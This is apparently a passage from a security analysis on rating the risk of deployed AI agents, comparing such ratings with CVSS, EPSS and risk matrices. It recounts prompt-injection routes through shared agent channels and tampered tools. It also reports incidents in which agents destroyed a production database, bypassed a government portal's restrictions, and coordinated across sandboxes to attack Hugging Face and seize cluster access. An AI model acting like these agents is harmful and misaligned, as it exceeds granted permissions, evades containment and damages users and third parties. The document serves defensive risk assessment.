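Clinton thinks the controls worked. The conversation took place in a Slack channel where people could see it, and the only step resembling a change to production still needed a person's approval. He concludes that companies should limit what an agent can access and do instead of relying on what today's model seems unable to do. He also sees the case as evidence that controls work even when an agent's behaviour is unpredictable.

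The contrary reading is that the reviewers missed a way for the agent to act. They counted a Slack message as harmless, but a message can be an instruction if another agent will carry it out. Clinton himself writes of an "expanded blast radius". The worst outcome was now a log line in a proposed code change, which differed from the worst outcome in the original rating.

The difference was small because of a control on the second agent. If that agent had been able to change production without review, all four answers about the first agent would have been the same, but the worst outcome would have been far more serious. The controls did limit the harm, as Clinton says, but the reviewers' answers did not include the control that mattered most. The contrary reading is more useful for a company using the questions to find the worst case.

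Clinton does not say whether the coding agent was already in Slack when the team approved the first agent. If it was, the answer about actions was incomplete from the start; otherwise, the answer went out of date when the coding agent arrived, weeks or months before the new model used the connection. Either way, a company should rate an agent again when another agent begins to accept its requests. It should also check the old answers when the model changes, because a new model may use permissions that the previous one did not.

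Whether the agent was exposed to untrusted content also depends on what the logs contain. Logs often record text that outsiders supply, such as a web address they requested or a form entry that caused an error. If Anthropic's logs did, outsiders' text could have reached the agent without an insider's help. A stricter reviewer would have asked which parts of the logs outsiders could influence.

### When two approved agents share a channel

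Messages between agents can also carry hostile instructions. Suppose a retailer approves two agents separately. A feedback agent reads comments that anyone can leave on the website and posts summaries in an internal channel. An account agent reads customer records, emails customers and takes requests from that channel. Only employees posted in the channel when the retailer approved the account agent.

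| | Untrusted text | Private data | Can send data outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback agent | Yes | No | No |
| Account agent, with only employees in the channel | No | Yes | Yes |
| Account agent, with the feedback agent's summaries in the channel | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Each agent passes when reviewed alone. Once they share the channel, a hostile comment can end up in a summary, and the account agent may treat that summary as a request to email customer records to the attacker. This can happen without any change to either agent's tools or permissions.

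Two rules give the combined rating:

instruction sources of an agent = its own sources + the sources of every agent whose output it reads

action scope of an agent = its own actions + the actions of every agent that accepts its requests

Reviewers have to apply both rules along the whole chain, since the feedback agent might read another agent's output. The second rule would have added uploading code changes to the action scope of Anthropic's incident-response agent. The direction of each connection also matters, because if the account agent could post in the channel but not read it, the agent would never receive the hostile summary.

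A company with 200 agents has 200 × 199 = 39,800 possible one-way connections, far too many to review one by one. It can instead list the shared channels, folders and memories, and the agents that read from or write to each. If all 200 agents read the same channel, adding one source of strangers' text to it could change every agent's instruction sources.

Wang and colleagues rebuilt nine multi-agent incidents, and seven met their statistical standard for showing that the suspected hazard caused the harm, compared with 25 of their other 99 replications. Nine is a small sample, and three of the multi-agent rebuilds contained a sentence about scoring or deadlines that the original reports lacked. The harm still occurred when the researchers removed that sentence.

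The retailer could restrict the feedback agent to passing on only a category and a satisfaction score, so that it could not relay a command. It could also stop the account agent from treating text in the channel as permission. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway on a separate machine that checks each action against the rights of the person or system whose signed message started the work. A comment that claims to come from a manager carries no signature, so it gains no extra rights.

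Even with the gateway, hostile text can lead an agent to misuse the signed user's permissions, and several permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. Kodathala also found that agents carried out sensitive actions with their built-in tools, without consulting the gateway, when those tools were left on. A reviewer should therefore give credit for such a control only after checking that the agent cannot act without going through it.

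### Three cases without an attacker

The engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to set up a new website when it destroyed the live site of DataTalks.Club, his course platform. Fortune (2026) reports that the deletion removed the network, the services and a database with years of course data. Grigorev was working with Terraform, a program that can create or delete a whole online setup. Because he had made a mistake configuring his new laptop, the automation treated the live system as safe to delete. He eventually recovered the database, as he describes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* (alexeyondata).

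A reviewer would have scored both data access and action scope high. The public accounts mention no text from strangers, so the question about instruction sources would have given little warning, and Meta's rule would have allowed the agent to work unsupervised. The rating fits the harm only if the reviewer considers what the agent can access and do separately from how it could be attacked.

The answer about action scope was also out of date. Grigorev had decided to run the new site on the same infrastructure as DataTalks.Club to avoid the trouble and cost of two setups. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude advised against this. Once the sites shared infrastructure, a mistake in work on the new one could destroy the old one, so the decision should have led to a new rating. The move to a new laptop should have led to one too, because the agent relied on files stored on the laptop to determine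 what was live.

Clinton recommends that a company worried about losing a production database remove the delete action from the agent's tools. He adds that this is not enough for Claude Code or an agent that controls a browser, since either could delete the database by another route. For a coding agent, the restriction has to be in the credentials it can use.

Wang and colleagues classify the DataTalks.Club deletion as a wrong-target error. When they rebuilt a Terraform deletion with an outdated record of the system, two models caused no harm in 12 sessions. This is weak evidence that current models would avoid the mistake, because incident reports include little about what happened before the harmful command, and anyone rebuilding an incident has to guess the rest.

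In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got past the restrictions on an Australian government portal that researchers use for aggregate Medicare statistics on health spending. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the agent was researching public spending on medicines and found a way around the restrictions when it was blocked from some information. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that it accessed both public and non-public files. OpenAI said these contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that it found no evidence of access to patient records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as relatively minor.

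A reviewer would probably have given a web research agent low scores for data access and action scope, because its job was to read public pages. The score for instruction sources would have been high, since anyone can publish a web page, but the accounts of the incident don't mention text from outsiders playing a part. The low score for action scope was wrong, because an agent that can send any request to any website can also try to get past that site's restrictions, whatever its user wanted. Its data access then depends on how well other organisations protect their systems, which in this case included an old portal.

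In Wang and colleagues' replication of the incident, the five models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter the portal's restricted area in 14 of 15 sessions, and entered it in none of the 30 control sessions. But OpenAI told the Australian government that its agent had used the public interface, with no private account or password, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian. If that is right, the replication tested a different route from the one the agent took. It is good evidence that current models will use a saved sign-in to enter a restricted area during ordinary research, but much weaker evidence about what happened in June. A reviewer should still count every such sign-in as data access.

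Repeated refusals from a website could trigger a review while the agent is still working. The agent acted on 18 June, but OpenAI did not find the activity until mid-August, and the government received notice on 10 September, 84 days after the event. OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day. The organisation that runs the portal had no part in approving the agent. A company rating its own agents should therefore also ask which outsiders they could harm and how it would tell them.

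The third case began in July 2026, when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to be isolated from the others and from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some of the models' safeguards. If the sandboxes had been isolated, a reviewer could have scored all three questions low, because the agents would have had no private data, no instructions except their tasks and no way to affect the outside world.

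The sandboxes shared a service that supplied software packages. Wang and colleagues recount that some agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat through this service and noticed agents in other sandboxes there. One opened a message board to ask for help. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No outside attacker directed them. They reached internal datasets and credentials. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* reports that they also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

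The shared service made the answers on data access, instruction sources and action scope all wrong. It could send requests to the internet on the agents' behalf, which widened both their data access and their action scope. It could also store what they wrote, so other agents became instruction sources. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that the incident doesn't prove isolation useless, because this isolation was incomplete. That is fair, but a reviewer who accepted the label "isolated" would have had no reason to look for the gap.

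Wang and colleagues tested the first step, in which agents began to coordinate, with 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents in separate containers. Half could not finish their work because a key they needed had gone to another agent. When a configuration file listed a message board, 11 of these 35 agents posted requests for help, the first within about a minute. When the file listed a read-only service instead, none of 70 agents posted, although the board was still running.

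In runs with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key still posted to the board. Those runs also included a sentence about scoring that was missing from the original reports, so the two posting rates aren't directly comparable. None of the agents that held a key opened the board, and the researchers did not try to reproduce the escape from the sandbox. The experiment supports removing shared services from a sandbox instead of forbidding their use.

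A rating that depends on isolation should state that assumption, for example "low if no shared service can send data out". Adding a service to the sandbox, switching off a safeguard or greatly increasing the number of agents would then be an obvious reason to recheck the rating.

### Tools that change after approval

A rating that is correct on all three questions can become wrong when the supplier changes the tool. The developer of postmark-mcp, an email connector for agents, released 15 clean versions before adding code that stole email, according to a figure Kodathala cites from the company Beam AI. Before the change, a company might have scored the connector's data access high because it handled email, its instruction sources low if employees wrote the messages, and its action scope moderate because it could only send them. The new code sent email to someone the company had never approved.

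Approving a fixed version would have kept the new code out until someone reviewed it. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, tying approval to a hash of the tool's description prevented all the harm. That check might not have caught postmark-mcp, because a supplier can change a tool's code without changing its description. To detect such a change, the hash has to cover the code, which a customer can't check if the tool runs on the supplier's server. A company that holds every update for review will also receive security fixes late.

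Kodathala cites another case in which people downloaded tampered versions of LiteLLM, a software library, about 47,000 times in the three hours they were available. A quarterly review would almost certainly have missed those three hours. Periodic reviews are too slow to catch this kind of tampering, so every new version has to count as a new tool.

An approved destination can also change owners without any change to the approved list. Willison describes a demonstration against Salesforce's Agentforce, whose display could load images only from a list of approved addresses. Researchers bought one of these addresses after its registration expired, and received details of sales leads from the agent. Salesforce corrected the list and added a check on outgoing links.

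New features can turn an ordinary program into an agent. When Notion, a program for notes and documents, added agents in September 2025, a researcher showed that a document with hidden instructions could make one send out client data through its web search tool. A company that had approved Notion only for keeping notes would have had no rating for the agents. Willison points out that Notion lets users choose further connectors, though they are unlikely to understand the risk. To keep a rating current, reviewers would need to know which connectors users had chosen.

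### Agents adopted without review

If employees connect an agent on their own, the company has no information about its data access, instruction sources or action scope. Clinton attributes most unapproved use to official processes being too slow. At Anthropic, compliance staff who aren't engineers built their own agents on an internal platform where the security team could see them. This is one company's experience with its own products, but it suggests that faster approval can help companies rate more of the agents their employees use.

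An agent can also be installed without anyone choosing it. The altered version of Cline installed OpenClaw on developers' machines, and LWN's source describes OpenClaw as having full access to the system. Rizwan calls the program legitimate and says its installation posed no security risk. But for an employer, an update to a tool it might already have approved had installed an unrated agent with wide access. Nobody would have submitted a request that could start a review.

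A security team can find such agents by checking which programs staff have installed and which outside services have access to company accounts. The team should then give each agent a first rating and limit its access until the team has the answers.

### The answers and the triggers compared

The scores below show what a reviewer would probably have recorded before each event, in the order data access, instruction sources and action scope.

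| Case | Likely scores beforehand | Wrong, missing or outdated answer | What should trigger a new rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | High, high, low | Action scope: displaying an answer could send data out | A new connector or way to display outside content |
| Cline's bot | Low, high, high | Data access: shared storage led to the publishing keys | Shared storage or machines, or a reported flaw |
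| Anthropic's incident-response agent | Low, low, low (published answers) | Action scope: another agent accepted its requests | A new model, or a new agent in the same channel |
| DataTalks.Club | High, low, high | Action scope: work on one site could now delete another | Shared infrastructure or a new machine |
| Medicare portal | Low, high, low | Action scope: the agent could get past a site's restrictions | Repeated refusals, or a saved sign-in |
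| Hugging Face | Low, low, low | All three: the sandboxes were not isolated | A shared service, fewer safeguards or many more agents |
| postmark-mcp | High, low, moderate | Action scope: a new version sent email to a stranger | Every new version |
| Agents adopted without review | None | All three: nobody had asked | Discovery of the agent |

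## What the scoring of software vulnerabilities shows

Security teams rated software flaws by their attributes long before they rated agents, and researchers have compared the flaw ratings with what attackers later did. No one has published a similar check of a scheme for rating agents.

The main system is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which gives each flaw a base score from 0 to 10. An assessor records how an attacker can reach the flaw, how difficult the attack is, whether the attacker needs an account and whether a user has to take part. The assessor also records the possible damage to the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability, and a formula turns these entries into the score. How an attacker can reach the flaw corresponds roughly to an agent's instruction sources, loss of confidentiality to its data access, and loss of integrity or availability to its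 action scope.

CVSS measures how severe a vulnerability is, not how likely it is to be attacked. But many organisations use it to decide which vulnerabilities to fix first, and the US government has told them to in its guidance.

### High scores and real attacks

Allodi and Massacci's *Comparing vulnerability severity and exploits using case-control studies* (2014) tested that practice with a case-control study, a method that medical researchers used in the 1950s to link smoking to lung cancer. Such a study takes people who have a disease and similar people who don't, then looks back to see how common a suspected cause was in each group. Here the disease is exploitation by attackers and the suspected cause is a high score. The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I Worry?* (2013), and differ from those in the journal version.

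The researchers had a list of 1,277 flaws that the security company Symantec had seen attackers use. They drew random samples from the 49,599 flaws in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), choosing flaws with the same mix of impacts as the exploited ones, and counted how many were on Symantec's list. They repeated this 400 times. The median results were:

| CVSS score | Exploited | Not exploited |
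|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 48 | 912 |
| Below 6 | 4 | 285 |

The odds ratio compares the odds of exploitation in the two rows:

odds ratio = (48 / 912) / (4 / 285) = 3.75

Of the flaws that attackers exploited, 92% scored 6 or more, but so did 76% of the flaws that nobody exploited. The positive likelihood ratio is therefore 0.92 / 0.76, or about 1.2, and the negative one is about 0.32. A score of 6 or more was hardly a warning, though a lower score was mildly reassuring. Evidence of attackers' interest helped much more. Attackers had used 82% of the flaws that scored 6 or more and were included in black-market attack kits.

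The result depends on the cut-off and on the matching. In the full data, 48% of the exploited flaws scored 9 or more, compared with about 13% of the others, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 3.6. Impact is part of the CVSS score, so matching flaws on impact removes much of the difference that the score should detect. However, the full data include many flaws in software that Symantec had little reason to watch, and its list leaves out attacks aimed at a single company. High scores probably predict exploitation somewhat better than the matched result suggests, but Allodi and Massacci were right that teams relying on CVSS alone would spend time on many flaws that nobody attacks.

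They also found that the part of the score meant to capture ease of exploitation was between 8 and 10 for almost every flaw, so it could not sort flaws, just as the lethal trifecta could not sort Adversa's 100 products.

### Disagreement between scorers

CVSS has a public specification, a calculator and training materials, yet people still score the same flaw differently. According to Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023) documented inconsistencies between users' ratings of common types of flaw.

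Martinuz and Ceravolo give an example of the effect such a difference can have. A week after its publication in December 2025, one flaw had a score of 9.9 from one provider, which put it among the top 5% of recent flaws. By day 30 the NVD had added its own score of 8.8, and the flaw dropped out of the top 5%. In March 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited.

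Agent schemes use looser categories than CVSS, so companies should expect at least as much disagreement about them.

### Learning from recorded attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days. Its model learns from past attacks which attributes matter, so no expert has to choose the weights. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) lists inputs including the software's vendor, the flaw's age, words in its description, its CVSS attributes, online mentions and published attack code. The model produces new scores every day. It doesn't estimate how much damage an attack would do, or account for a company's own defences.

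*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) reports that the third version was trained on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts. *SecScore* (2024) reports that the F1 score rose from 0.299 in the first version to 0.728 in the third. F1 is high only if a system catches most exploited flaws and most of its warnings are correct.

Version 5, the current one, came out in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it scored 0.633 on a different measure of accuracy, which rewards ranking exploited flaws above the rest. Version 4 scored 0.514 on the same data, a random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. These figures come from the company that produces the EPSS scores and sells support for them. It gives no CVSS result on this measure, but says that fixing every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would mean acting on over half of all published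 flaws.

Martinuz and Ceravolo of the University of Milan compared CVSS directly with version 4. They reconstructed both scores as of 30 days after each flaw's publication and used each score to select 5% of the flaws. They then counted how many of the selected flaws CISA added to its catalogue in the following 180 days.

| | Flaws published March–December 2025 | Flaws published January–March 2026 |
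|---|---|---|
| Flaws to choose from | 38,368 | 15,141 |
| Picks for each system | 1,919 | 758 |
| Flaws later added to the catalogue | 40 | 11 |
| Found by CVSS | 5 | 4 |
| Found by EPSS | 16 | 3 |
| Expected from random picks | 2 | 0.6 |

EPSS did much better than CVSS in 2025. In early 2026, CVSS found one more flaw than EPSS, but there were only 11 to find, so that difference means little. Both systems did better than chance in both periods, but both missed many flaws. In 2025, 21 of the 40 flaws were on neither list.

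The CVSS results also depended heavily on ties. In 2025 only 241 flaws scored above 9.8, and 3,743 scored exactly 9.8. The researchers filled the remaining 1,678 places from the tied flaws in order of publication. A different order could have given CVSS anything from 3 to 9 of the 40, still fewer than EPSS found. In early 2026 the range was 1 to 5, so the order of the ties could decide which system found more. A company that puts most of its agents in a top tier will have the same problem, because the rating won't determine which of those agents its reviewers see first.

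CISA's catalogue is an imperfect measure of exploitation because it omits some exploited flaws and records when CISA listed a flaw, not when attacks began. EPSS is also designed to predict exploitation within 30 days, not a listing within 180. The comparison still shows the value of updating a rating as evidence arrives. By the time the flaw from December 2025 dropped off the CVSS list, its EPSS probability had risen from 3.5% to 64%.

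### How a risk matrix can reverse the order

Many organisations rate hazards on a grid of frequency against severity. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, argued that such a grid can be worse than useless when severe hazards tend to be rare.

Suppose frequency and severity both range from 0 to 1, and values above 0.5 count as high. A hazard is low risk if both values are low, medium risk if one is high, and high risk if both are high. Suppose also that the two values always add up to 0.75, so more severe hazards are less frequent.

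| Hazard | Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.14 | Low |
| B | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Hazard A has four times the expected harm of B but gets the lower rating. Under these assumptions, every hazard rated medium has less expected harm than every hazard rated low, so a team would do better to rank these hazards at random than by their ratings.

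*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) looked for this problem in Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. Severe infections were much rarer (the correlation between severity and frequency was −0.81), yet the matrix put none of the twelve in the wrong order. The ranking went wrong only when the researchers added invented hazards that fitted the trend. The paper did confirm another of Cox's complaints, that very different risks can get the same rating. The largest risk in the low category was about 1,000 times the smallest. The paper advises using a matrix to inform decisions but not to determine them.

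Cox's example also assumes a team wants to rank hazards by expected harm. A team worried about the worst case would be right to rank B above A, because B is twice as severe.

The agents that could do the most harm may well have incidents least often, which is the pattern that causes trouble. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management itself makes severe hazards rarer, and a company is likely to guard its most powerful agents most closely. A reviewer who scores impact and likelihood, as in Singapore's framework, can check for reversals by roughly estimating the frequency and cost of incidents for a few agents, multiplying the two, and comparing the results with the scores.

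### Extending CVSS to agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts with a flaw's CVSS score and raises it if an agent could make the flaw more dangerous. Version 0.8, from March 2026, uses ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- decisions that are hard to trace
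- memory across sessions
- changing identities or roles
- work with other agents
- the ability to modify itself

Each factor scores 0, 0.5 or 1. The increase is a share of the gap between the CVSS score and 10:

increase = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + increase) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent controls, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

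In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant until it gives inaccurate answers. The flaw's CVSS score is 2.1 and its factors add up to 6.5. This increases the score by 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, to 7.1, which moves the flaw from low to high severity. OWASP's advice for such cases is good even if 7.1 is not the right score. It advises companies to limit the agent's autonomy, tools or memory when most of a score comes from the increase, because repairing the flaw alone would achieve little.

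AIVSS uses CVSS to record whether an attacker can reach the system from the internet and whether they need an account, which several of the agent schemes leave out. An agent open to strangers can therefore score higher than one open only to staff.

But the adjusted scores are bunched near the top. In OWASP's ten worked examples, the CVSS scores range from 2.1 to 9.4 and cover all four severity bands. After the adjustment, seven are critical and three are high. The examples all concern serious risks and assume weak controls, so ordinary agents may score lower. The rating also depends heavily on how the assessor judges the controls. A flaw that scores 10 (critical) with weak controls scores 8.3 (high) with partial controls and 6.7 (medium) with strong ones.

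OWASP describes the 0.67 as a provisional value that its designers agreed on, and plans to adjust it as companies report how well their controls work. It also warns that the scores give an order, not a quantity, so users shouldn't average them or treat 9.7 as worse than 9.4. The worked examples show how to calculate a score, but they aren't evidence that agents with higher scores have more incidents.

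### Where the comparison fails

Some weaknesses in agents are ordinary software flaws. EchoLeak, for example, received CVSS scores, and Microsoft could fix it for every customer at once. Companies can use the existing catalogues and scores for these weaknesses.

A flaw in a given version of a program has one catalogue number wherever the program runs, so an attack on one company is evidence about the risk to others. Most of what a reviewer rates in an AI tool depends on how each company sets it up. Two companies can give the same agent different data, tools and approval rules, so an incident at one may be weak evidence about the risk at the other. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, differences between settings explained far more of the variation in harm than differences between models.

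A model predicting AI incidents would also have much less data to learn from than EPSS has. *Introducing EPSS Version 4* (Jacobs, 2025) reports evidence of attacks on about 12,000 flaws every month, while the ROGUE-AI catalogue has 72 incidents with real-world harm from nearly two years. A model with over a thousand inputs, like the third version of EPSS, would find coincidental patterns in so few incidents.

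EPSS predicts what attackers will do. Published attack code is useful for that because it makes an attack easier, but it doesn't help predict whether an agent will run a test suite against the wrong database. Predicting accidents would require different information, such as which destructive commands an agent can run and how often it works near live data.

### A case-control test for agents

Companies could still borrow Allodi and Massacci's method, which doesn't require a count of every deployment. A group of companies would first agree on a rating scheme and a definition of an incident. At launch and after any change, they would enter each agent's rating, permissions and controls in a record that nobody could alter later.

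Researchers would pair each agent that had an incident with one that was running at the same time but had not had an incident. The two should do the same kind of work, in companies of similar size, with a similar number of sessions. Researchers should not match them on data access, instruction sources or action scope, because that would remove the differences the test is supposed to measure, as matching on impact did for CVSS. They would also search both agents' logs equally thoroughly, in case the second had an incident that nobody noticed.

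Suppose they collect 100 pairs. The numbers are invented.

| | Agent without an incident: high rating | Agent without an incident: low rating |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with an incident: high rating | 45 pairs | 30 pairs |
| Agent with an incident: low rating | 10 pairs | 15 pairs |

The 60 pairs in which both agents had the same rating don't help to separate them. The odds ratio comes from the other 40:

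odds ratio = 30 / 10 = 3

A high rating would be associated with roughly three times the risk of an incident among otherwise similar agents, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5 to 6.1. Chance alone would be unlikely to explain this association.

The rating could still be a poor way to choose which agents to review. In this example, 75 of the agents that later had incidents had a high rating, but so did 55 of those that didn't, so a high rating was only about 1.4 times as common in the first group. CVSS also had a respectable odds ratio but gave weak warning. The companies should therefore publish all four numbers in the table as well as the odds ratio.

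They would also need to pool their data. With 20 pairs in the same proportions, the odds ratio would still be 3, but the interval would run from about 0.6 to 15, which could not rule out a useless rating. If 2% of deployments have an incident each year, collecting 100 incidents would mean following about 5,000 deployments for a year. Testing attacks and accidents separately would take more deployments.
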